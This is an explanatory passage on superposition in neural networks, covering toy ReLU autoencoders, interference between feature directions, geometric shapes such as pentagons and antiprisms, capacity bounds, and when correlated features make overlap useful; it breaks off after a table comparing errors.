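# Feature Geometry in Superposition and Whether Interference Can Help

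## What does it mean to store more features than dimensions?

A neural network uses superposition when it stores several properties of an input along overlapping directions in its internal state, in a way that lets a later computation still read each property back. There are typically more properties than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its present form in work on why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. The idea now underlies much of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what a network has learned by studying its internals as well as its outputs.

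When the representations of different properties overlap, reading one also picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. The standard account treats interference as noise for the network to keep small and filter out, though some recent work argues that it can help when properties tend to occur together.

### Activations, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. A layer of width m produces m numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a vector in m-dimensional space. When the layer applies a function to each coordinate separately, the coordinates are called its neurons.

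A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "mentions December". The value may be 0 for absent and 1 for present, or it may be a quantity. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and did not insist on any of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function from texts to numbers, so features exist whether or not a given model represents them.

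The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, gave early support for this: the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen", as if gender were a fixed step in one direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalises the observation. Write fᵢ for the value of feature i, and wᵢ for its direction, a vector of m numbers. The hypothesis is that the activation h is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

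h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ = Wf

Here f is the list of all d feature values, and W is a table with m rows and d columns whose i-th column is wᵢ. The features may be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some do. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form in particular models. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute, and success with one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. Results also depend on which feature researchers test. The survey describes a model that learned from move sequences in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations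 that researchers fit to predict some property, were only 62–75% accurate at telling white discs from black in this model, but 99% accurate at telling "my disc" from "your disc". Claims about superposition need only the weak form, applied to the features under discussion.

The simplest way to read a feature back from an activation h is to take the inner product of h with the feature's direction wᵢ. The inner product of two vectors, written ⟨u, v⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If all the feature directions have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, ⟨wᵢ, h⟩ is exactly fᵢ. But an m-dimensional space can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, so any further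 direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one of them.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1, and the directions are evenly spaced, so neighbours are 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both present with value 1, the activation is w₁ + w₂. Estimating feature 1 by taking the inner product with w₁ gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. If feature 3 were present instead of feature 2, it would subtract 0.81, because its direction is 144° from w₁. Garg and colleagues call interference positive when it raises the estimate of a feature and negative when it lowers it.

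In m dimensions, only m directions can have inner products of exactly zero with one another, but the number of directions whose inner products all stay below some small ε grows exponentially with m, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes. Each pair of features then interferes only slightly, but many small contributions can add up. Sparsity limits this buildup because a sparse feature has a value of zero on most inputs, and it causes no interference when its value is zero. Most features of text seem to be sparse, since any one passage covers very few of the possible topics.

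### The tied autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues studied the trade-off in a controlled way using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into an activation, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that activation. If the layer between them is narrower than the input, it forms a bottleneck that forces the network to compress the input.

In their version the input is the list of feature values f itself, which the experimenter generates. The encoder computes h = Wf, with m smaller than d. The decoder then uses the same matrix, transposed, so that the vector wᵢ which writes feature i into the activation also reads it out. For this reason people call the autoencoder "tied". Finally the decoder adds a bias b, one constant for each feature, and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers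 alone:

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average squared difference between f and f̂ over the inputs. Elhage and colleagues also multiplied each feature's error by the feature's importance. Many training runs add weight decay, which in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours solutions with small weights.

The product WᵀW is the Gram matrix, a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. Writing out a single row shows where interference enters. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the reading of feature i like this:

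f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the feature's own signal, its value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference, where every other feature contributes its value times its overlap with wᵢ. The last term is the bias. Only features present in a given input contribute to the sum, so the same matrix W can produce a lot of interference on one kind of data and almost none on another.

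The bias and the ReLU together can remove interference, within limits. In the earlier example of five directions in the plane, when only feature 2 is present, the raw reading of feature 1 is 0.31, a false positive. A bias of −0.31 brings this reading down to zero, and the ReLU removes negative interference by itself. However, the same bias lowers the reading of feature 1 to 0.69 when that feature is present alone, unless its direction grows longer to compensate. According to Elhage and colleagues, the bias can also supply a default guess for a feature that the network does not store at all, namely the feature's average value.

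Without the ReLU, the autoencoder is linear. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) restates the long-known result that a linear network with m hidden dimensions does best by projecting the data onto its top m principal components and discarding the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these components from the covariances of all pairs of quantities in the data. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it measures how much they rise and fall together. The first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When the features are independent and differ in importance, the linear model keeps only the m most important, which is what Elhage and colleagues saw. With the ReLU and sparse features, the same small network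 stored more than m features, and their directions settled into regular geometric shapes.

### When a feature counts as recovered

All this leaves open how good a reading has to be before one says that the network "stores" the feature. Prieto and colleagues score each feature by its coefficient of determination:

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ]

The numerator is the average squared error over the data, and the denominator is the feature's variance, which is the average squared error from always guessing the mean. So a score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the estimate is no better than guessing the mean without seeing the input. A feature counts as recovered if its score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

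On their definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction has a non-zero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder of any kind can recover every feature in the set to within the tolerance. A feature in such a set is in linear superposition if a linear decoder, which computes weighted sums of the activation's coordinates plus constants, can recover it. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

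Superposition does not require more features than dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Garg and colleagues illustrate the point with features for "cat" and "happy" in a plane. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so a tied decoder, which reads each feature along its own direction, gives "cat" a score of 0.6 when only "happy" is present. A decoder that can choose other reading directions avoids this error. If it reads "cat" along (1, −0.75), the "cat" direction gives exactly 1 and the "happy" direction gives exactly 0. Reading "happy" along (0, 1.25) works equally well. The two features are therefore in linear superposition and can be read perfectly, even though the plane has room for them to be perpendicular. For linear reading, it does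 not matter much whether feature directions are perpendicular to each other, as long as each is nearly perpendicular to the directions along which the decoder reads the other features.

A linear decoder cannot recover every feature well when the features are uncorrelated and far outnumber the dimensions. If the decoder reads m numbers, its recovery scores across all d features add up to at most m, so the average score is at most m/d. For two hundred uncorrelated features in a hundred dimensions, the average is at most 0.5, however the features are arranged. Correlation between features can raise this limit, because a few directions may then account for most of the variation in the features.

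### Neurons that respond to several things

Superposition was meant to explain why many neurons in both vision and language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The LessWrong post mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must represent several features, which would account for their polysemanticity.

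A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45° gives approximately w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now carries 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the second carries 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, so both neurons respond to both features. But the inner product of w₁ and w₂ is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so reading one feature picks up nothing of the other. How mixed the neurons look depends on the choice of axes, while rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so the first condition is stated in terms of feature directions rather than neurons.

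Mixed neurons can also arise without rotation. The LessWrong post describes a small network that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Neurons that do this will fire for both large x and large y, even though the problem has only two quantities and two dimensions. People also find patterns easily. Shi and colleagues cite work in which the inputs that most activated a random direction looked coherent about as often as those that most activated a real neuron. The post's author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models, and acknowledges having no demonstration of the alternatives outside toy cases. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network.

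### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of features outnumbering dimensions has two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues introduced it, and Shi and colleagues work through it. Let the features f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and let W = [1, −1]. The features then point in opposite directions, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂.

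The tied decoder with zero bias reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). In the reading of feature 1, the signal is f₁ and the interference is −f₂. The table gives the readings of feature 1 for all four possible inputs when p = 0.05. Its last column is the best linear reading, p + h/2.

| Features present | Probability | h | True f₁ | ReLU reading | Best linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
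| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Only feature 1 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Only feature 2 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is exactly right in the first three rows. It goes wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel and leave h = 0, the same activation as when neither is there. No decoder could tell those two inputs apart. The error in that row is 1 and the row has probability p², so the average squared error is p². Since the variance of the feature is p(1 − p), its score is

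R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 the error is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0475, which gives a score of about 0.947. As the features become rarer, the score approaches 1.

The linear decoder does much worse, even when the features are sparse. Its best score is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. The covariance of the two is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2 for every p. Half of the variation in h comes from feature 2, and a linear decoder cannot separate it from the variation due to feature 1. In the table, the decoder's output is 0.55 when feature 1 is present and −0.45 when only feature 2 is. Each feature scores 1/2, so the two scores sum to 1, the number of dimensions available.

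With a tolerance of 0.1, both features are in non-linear superposition. With a tolerance of 0.05, they just miss being in superposition at all, because p would have to be below about 0.048. Under any definition with a threshold, a small difference can change the classification, which is a reason to report the scores themselves.

The alternative is to give the dimension to feature 1 and always answer 0 for feature 2. The total squared error is then p, or 0.05, compared with 2p² = 0.005 when the two features share the dimension. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2. If the decoder guessed the mean of feature 2 instead of 0, the alternative's error would fall to p(1 − p) and the break-even point would move to p = 1/3, which is still far above 0.05. The result depends much more on the features being independent. If they usually occurred together, the last row of the table would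 be common, and pointing them in opposite directions would be a very poor choice.

A linear probe would score 0.5 on a feature that the ReLU recovers at nearly 0.95, so a mediocre probe result does not show that the feature is missing from the activation.

Garg and colleagues analyse the gap between linear and non-linear decoding for layers of any size. Suppose that at most k of the d features are non-zero at once, and that the decoder must recover every such input to within a fixed error. Non-linear methods from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, can do this with a width m of the order of k log(d/k). A linear decoder can do it with a width of the order of k² log d, and they prove that it needs nearly that much. Both widths grow only logarithmically with d, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. The required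 width depends much more strongly on k. With k = 20, a linear decoder needs a layer roughly 20 times wider than a non-linear one does, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold. This is compatible with the large benefit of the ReLU in the two-feature example because the two results use different standards. The theorem requires a correct answer on every permitted combination of features, so the ReLU decoder fails as soon as both features may appear together. The example used R², which averages over the data, so a failure on one input in 400 barely lowers it.

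### Are real networks in superposition?

In the examples so far, someone chose the features. For a trained language model, nobody knows the full list, so researchers have to infer the features from the activations. PCA is little use for this because it returns at most m directions. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which expands the activation instead of compressing it through a bottleneck. It computes a list of coefficients much longer than the activation h, z = ReLU(Uh + a), then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c. Training fits U, D and the constants a and c, with a penalty or constraint that keeps most of the coefficients at zero. This approximates each activation as c plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, the columns of D. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning.

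*Representational Capacity* (2026) treats such results as direct empirical evidence for superposition, because the features found far outnumber the dimensions and so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. The geometry is right, but the paper assumes that the dictionary's entries are the model's own features. Shi and colleagues more carefully note that the researcher sets the size of the dictionary, and that a large one supplies candidate directions without establishing that the model uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, likewise treats superposition as a hypothesis, though one of the field's core ones. Superposition is established in toy models, where the experimenter knows every feature in advance and can read its direction from the trained weights.

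## How do networks arrange features that are sparse and unrelated?

The standard account of superposition comes from experiments by Elhage and colleagues on the tied ReLU autoencoder. Each feature was independent of the others. It was zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so features were sparse when p was small. The researchers varied p and the importance of the features, and looked at which features the trained network stored and how it arranged their directions.

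### From separate dimensions to shared ones

In one of these experiments, Elhage and colleagues had a network represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and left out the other three. At p = 0.2, it stored four features as two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions, and left out only the least important feature. At p = 0.1, it stored all five in a pentagon. As p fell, larger networks, with 20 features in 5 dimensions or 80 features in 20, changed in much the same way. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones last.

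Elhage and colleagues found that the change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying p and the importance of the second feature, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on these values, the network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or pointed the two in opposite directions. Each outcome has its own formula for the expected loss, and the best solution changes where a different formula starts to give the lowest loss.

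We can work out one such boundary by hand. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance v ≤ 1. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its mean gives a loss of v(p/3 − p²/4). Pointing the two in opposite directions gives a loss of (1 + v)p²/6, because errors occur only when both features are active. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss when p is below 4v/(2 + 5v). This threshold is about 0.57 when the features are equally important and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important as the first.

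These boundaries depend on the details of the model. Shi and colleagues describe Tom McGrath's exact calculation for a version without a bias, which revealed another regime. When both features are common and important, their weights can settle near 0.71 each, with the same sign, so the network stores a blend of two unrelated features.

### Why opposite directions are cheap

The loss is an average over inputs, which we can group by how many features are active. With five features and p = 0.1, about 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have exactly one and only 8% have two or more. What happens when a single feature is active therefore largely decides the best arrangement. Suppose that only feature i is active, with value x, and that all features matter equally. The squared error on this input is

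(x − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩x + bⱼ)²

The first term is the error on the active feature, which the network can reduce by storing that feature. The second is the error from interference, which consists entirely of false readings of absent features. With zero bias, only positive overlaps add to this error, since the ReLU removes negative interference.

Extra features therefore do the least harm when no two of their directions overlap positively. A plane can hold at most four such directions, which must form two opposite pairs at right angles. Among any five directions, at least two are within 72° of each other and so overlap positively. In m dimensions the limit is 2m directions, which helps explain why opposite pairs are common and why the pentagon appears only when the features are even sparser.

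Elhage and colleagues connected this to the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out to minimise their energy. If the network stores a fixed number of features along directions of length 1, with zero bias, the first term vanishes and only interference is left to minimise. The network then has to arrange mutually repelling points on a sphere, though with an unusual formula for the energy.

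### How much of a dimension does each feature get?

In another experiment, 400 equally important and equally sparse features had to share 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of features stored by summing the squared lengths of the feature directions, then divided 30 by that estimate. As they varied p, the ratio lingered at 1 and stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range, rather than changing smoothly.

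To see what individual features were doing, they defined the dimensionality of a feature, which is the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = 1, and a feature that the network does not store has Dᵢ = 0. For directions of length 1 the numerator is 1, so only the overlaps matter:

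- In an opposite pair, the overlap is −1, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In an equilateral triangle, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with both of the others, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72° and two at 144°. The squared cosines are about 0.095 and 0.655, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5.

Elhage and colleagues plotted Dᵢ for every feature across many trained networks. The values clustered at a few fractions, each matching a shape.

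| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The solution to the Thomson problem for eight points is a square antiprism rather than a cube. A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45° relative to the opposite face. For five points in three dimensions, the solution is a triangle with one more point above it and one below. In the networks, some of these features had a dimensionality of 2/3 and others 1/2, rather than 3/5 each, because the solution combines two smaller shapes, a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the axis perpendicular to it. The features of large networks seem to form many such small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces. A feature can then interfere only with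 the few others in its own shape, which makes it less likely that several sources of interference add up. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidiness of the shapes was at least partly specific to their toy model.

In every row of the table, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions, m. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved that this total cannot exceed m for any matrix W. They call a feature's dimensionality its capacity, and treat the total as a limited amount to divide among features. If more capacity for a feature always lowers the loss, the best network uses all the capacity available and allocates it where a little more lowers the loss most. Features that share dimensions must then all have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for each. A feature gets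 a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this shared value at a capacity of one, and no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that value even at zero.

They solved a variant of the toy model exactly. The network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of the features, with weights vᵢ, using fewer neurons than there are features. The features are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

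(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value, which is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. The first sum penalises misjudging how much each feature matters, and the second penalises interference. A high κ gives the second sum less weight relative to the first. The best solution drops features with vᵢ below 2λ/(κ − 1), gives a full dimension to each feature with vᵢ above λ, and lets those in between share dimensions. The value of λ depends on the size of the budget. If κ is 3 or less, the range in between is empty and no features share.

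If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise has a fixed magnitude and is equally likely to be positive or negative, then κ is 1/p, and sharing can help only if p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, features share if their importance is between about 0.11λ and λ.

Scherlis and colleagues also showed that whenever the features use the whole budget, they form perpendicular blocks, and each feature interferes only with others in its block. The shapes in the ReLU autoencoder are small blocks of this kind. The quadratic model forms one large block with much less visible structure, so superposition does not always produce polygons and polyhedra.

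### The least possible overlap

However a network arranges its features, there is a minimum amount of overlap it has to accept. Suppose that d feature directions of length 1 share m dimensions, with d greater than m. We can find the minimum from the Gram matrix WᵀW, following a derivation that Shi and colleagues give:

1. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal sums to d. The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal, so they sum to d as well.
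2. At most m of the eigenvalues are non-zero, because W has only m rows.
3. The sum of the squares of m numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal. Here each would be d/m, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least m(d/m)² = d²/m.
4. For a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries. The diagonal accounts for d of that sum.

The squared overlaps between different features therefore add up to at least

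d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

counting each pair twice, once in each order. For five features in a plane the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. In the regular pentagon, each feature's squared overlaps with the other four sum to 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, and five features make 7.5, so the pentagon reaches the minimum exactly. Arrangements that do so are called tight frames. Their directions cover the space evenly, though individual pairs may overlap by different amounts, as they do in the pentagon.

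The error from overlap depends on the decoder and the data. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder is linear and tied, the expected squared error equals the total squared overlap, which is 7.5 for the pentagon. If the decoder is linear but its reading directions can differ from the feature directions, the minimum error is d − m, which is 3. For any tight frame, the tied linear decoder's error is d/m times this minimum. Neither figure applies to a decoder with a ReLU or to correlated features.

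### Three features in a plane

How accurately the triangle reconstructs features depends on which ones are active together. Its three feature directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. The feature values are non-negative, and the decoder is tied, with zero bias and a ReLU.

If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the raw readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the decoder recovers all three features exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value t, the raw readings are t/2, t/2 and −t. The decoder correctly outputs zero for feature 3, but it halves the other two. If all three are active with value t, the three vectors cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish these two inputs, and the error grows with t.

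The decoder causes the halving in the middle case, because the activation still contains the information. The only ambiguity is that adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activation unchanged. If at least one feature is known to be absent, a decoder can resolve this by choosing the non-negative values with the smallest sum. For the readings t/2, t/2 and −t, this correctly gives t, t and 0. A ReLU applied to each reading separately cannot make this choice, which requires comparing the features with one another.

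### How many features can a layer read back?

Sparse optimisation applies the same idea to large layers. The best-known method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values that would produce the observed activation and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For suitable W, including most random matrices, it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features. It needs a width nearly proportional to k, while the linear decoders that Garg and colleagues analysed need a width that grows almost as fast as k².

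Their construction for the linear case shows where the square comes from. Up to k features can each add interference to a reading, so keeping each overlap below ε/k keeps the total below a tolerance ε for every possible input. Random directions in m dimensions typically have overlaps of around 1/√m, so m must be on the order of (k/ε)², times a factor that grows with log d.

It is harder to prove that no other design does much better, because the decoder may read each feature along a direction different from the one that stores it. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of inner products between the reading directions and the feature directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that if m is too small, such a matrix has a large entry off the diagonal. The same holds for the smaller matrix formed from any sizeable subset of the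 features, so there must be many large off-diagonal entries, and a counting argument shows that some row contains at least 2k of them. At least k of those have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of the corresponding features causes an error of more than ε in one reading.

Using separate reading directions, which made "cat" and "happy" perfectly readable despite their overlap, can also work when every pair of features overlaps heavily. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading direction. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, yet a linear decoder can still read each one accurately. This method requires long vectors, so it doesn't work if all vectors must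 have a length of about 1, and a tied decoder cannot use it at all.

The input that defeats the linear decoder is a very particular one, since all k sources of interference push the same reading in the same direction. In a typical input some push up and others push down, and their sum grows roughly as √k. Setting √k/√m equal to ε gives a width proportional to k instead of k². Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this reasoning into a theorem. Suppose that the feature directions are random, that at most k features are active, and that their values are between −1 and 1. Without noise, a tied linear decoder gets every feature right to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

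m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

For 100,000 features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this formula gives a width of about 2,700. The corresponding formula in Garg and colleagues' proof gives about 88,000 to cover every input. Both widths are sufficient but not necessary.

Vompa's guarantee is weaker because it covers only one set of active features at a time, fixed without regard to the directions, and its probability includes the random choice of directions. Once the directions are fixed, some combinations of features may still fail badly, and the theorem does not identify them. In simulations with random directions, widths from 64 to 512 and up to 4,096 features, a closely related approximation matched the observed failure rate well when failures were rare. But a trained network's directions are not random. If features that occur together have nearby directions,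 their interference no longer averages out, and the guarantee does not apply. Vompa also notes that a network may need to handle unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July, so success on typical inputs may not be enough.

### A spectral account of the shapes

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) tries to explain all of the toy-model shapes at once. It first distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. In incidental interference, the features are unrelated and rarely occur together, as with marine biology and abstract algebra, so sharing only saves space. In structural interference, the features share a subspace because they are related. For example, the days of the week might lie on a circle because the network uses their order.

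Their main tool is the frame operator F = WWᵀ, an m × m matrix. Renumbering the features rearranges the entries of the Gram matrix but leaves F unchanged, because F is the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features. An eigenspace of F is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor, the eigenvalue, without turning them. Different eigenspaces are perpendicular. In one of their examples, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair on the axis perpendicular to it. F stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2. When the feature directions have length 1, a feature's dimensionality is one divided by its eigenvalue, which gives the familiar 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair.

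The central theorem concerns networks that use their whole budget, so that the dimensionalities sum to m. The denominator of Dᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that Dᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F (the ordinary inverse, if F has one). These upper limits sum to the rank of W, which again proves that the total cannot exceed m. Dᵢ reaches its limit only if wᵢ lies entirely within one eigenspace of F. In a network that uses its whole budget, every feature direction must therefore lie within a single eigenspace, and the directions within each eigenspace must form a tight frame.

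Ivanov and colleagues checked the premise in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features each, widths from 16 to 512 and a range of sparsities. The total was close to m throughout, but fell slightly short when the features were very sparse. A few features then spread over several eigenspaces. They note that they have verified full use of the budget only in toy models.

The eigenvalues do not always determine the shape. If all of a network's features are in opposite pairs, F stretches every direction by 2, so all the pairs belong to one eigenspace and F cannot be used to tell which features are paired. Ivanov and colleagues use the Gram matrix to identify shapes within an eigenspace.

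F depends only on the weights, so it can't show whether overlap is useful. Three independent features in Elhage and colleagues' experiments form the same triangle as "rock", "paper" and "scissors", with the same eigenvalue. Because the geometry is the same whether the interference is incidental or structural, distinguishing the two requires evidence about which features occur together or how the network uses them.

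### Features that occur together or exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues also tested features that were not independent, though they said they were far from a full theory of such cases. In a correlated set, a single random draw determined whether the features were all zero or all active, but each active feature then took an independent value. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

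Anti-correlated features tended to end up in opposite directions, where their interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. For correlated features the outcome depended on how much room there was:

- **Enough room:** the features of a set became perpendicular to one another and shared their dimensions with features from other sets. With two sets of three features in three dimensions, for instance, training often led to an octahedron in which opposite corners belonged to different sets.
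- **Less room:** the features of a set moved close together, so that they interfered positively rather than negatively.
- **Too little room:** the features merged. The network stored only their sum, which is their first principal component, and discarded the difference between them.

The last two outcomes appeared in an experiment with three pairs of correlated features in a plane. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the members of each pair gradually merged, until the solution matched that of PCA. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were almost perpendicular even though the whole network was in superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggested that if real networks do the same, researchers could treat the features active in one kind of input as if they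 were not in superposition.

They had already seen positive overlap between features that occur together, but as a second choice when perpendicular directions did not fit. Their experiments were unlikely to show a larger role for it, because most used independent features, for which interference cannot help. If the interference in a reading is independent of the feature's true value, the expected error is an average over the possible amounts of interference. At least one fixed amount must give an error no larger than that average, and the network can supply that amount through the bias instead.

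In the correlated sets, interference does carry some information, because a feature is active whenever its neighbour is. But the neighbour's value doesn't predict the feature's value, since the two values are independent once both features are active. The sets in the small experiments also had only two or three members, which could often become perpendicular by sharing dimensions with features from other sets.

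Feature dimensionality would not have shown a benefit either, because it squares every overlap. Two features that point the same way and always occur together score 1/2 each, the same as two unrelated features that point in opposite directions.

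## When can overlap between features help?

On the standard account, an autoencoder without a ReLU gains little from superposition. According to *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a post about the toy model, a linear decoder cannot remove interference, which makes overlapping directions extremely harmful. Prieto and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that the harm depends on the data. If two features tend to occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, and the decoder can use interference as that evidence instead of filtering it out.

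### Two features that usually occur together

The earlier example of two features in one dimension assumed that the features were independent. The version below, which is not from the paper, drops that assumption.

Suppose both features are present with probability b (for "both", not the bias), exactly one is present with probability s (for "single"), and neither is present otherwise. When only one is present, it is equally likely to be either. A feature has value 1 when present and 0 when absent.

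If the features point in opposite directions, the ReLU decoder makes an error only when both are present, as before. The squared error is then 2, so the average error is 2b.

If the two features point in the same direction, with W = [1/√2, 1/√2] and no ReLU, each feature has a squared length of 1/2 and the overlap is also 1/2. Both readings equal (f₁ + f₂)/2. When both features are present, each reading gets 1/2 from its own signal and 1/2 from interference, for a total of 1. When only one is present, both readings are 1/2, so the squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and the average error is 0.5s.

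Pointing the two features the same way is better when 0.5s < 2b, or s < 4b. Equivalently, when one feature is present, the other is present more than a third of the time. The table shows three cases in which each feature is present on 5% of inputs.

| How often the other feature is also present | b | s | Error, same direction | Error, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0475 | 0.005 |
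| 33% | 0.0167 | 0.0667 | 0.0333 | 0.0333 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

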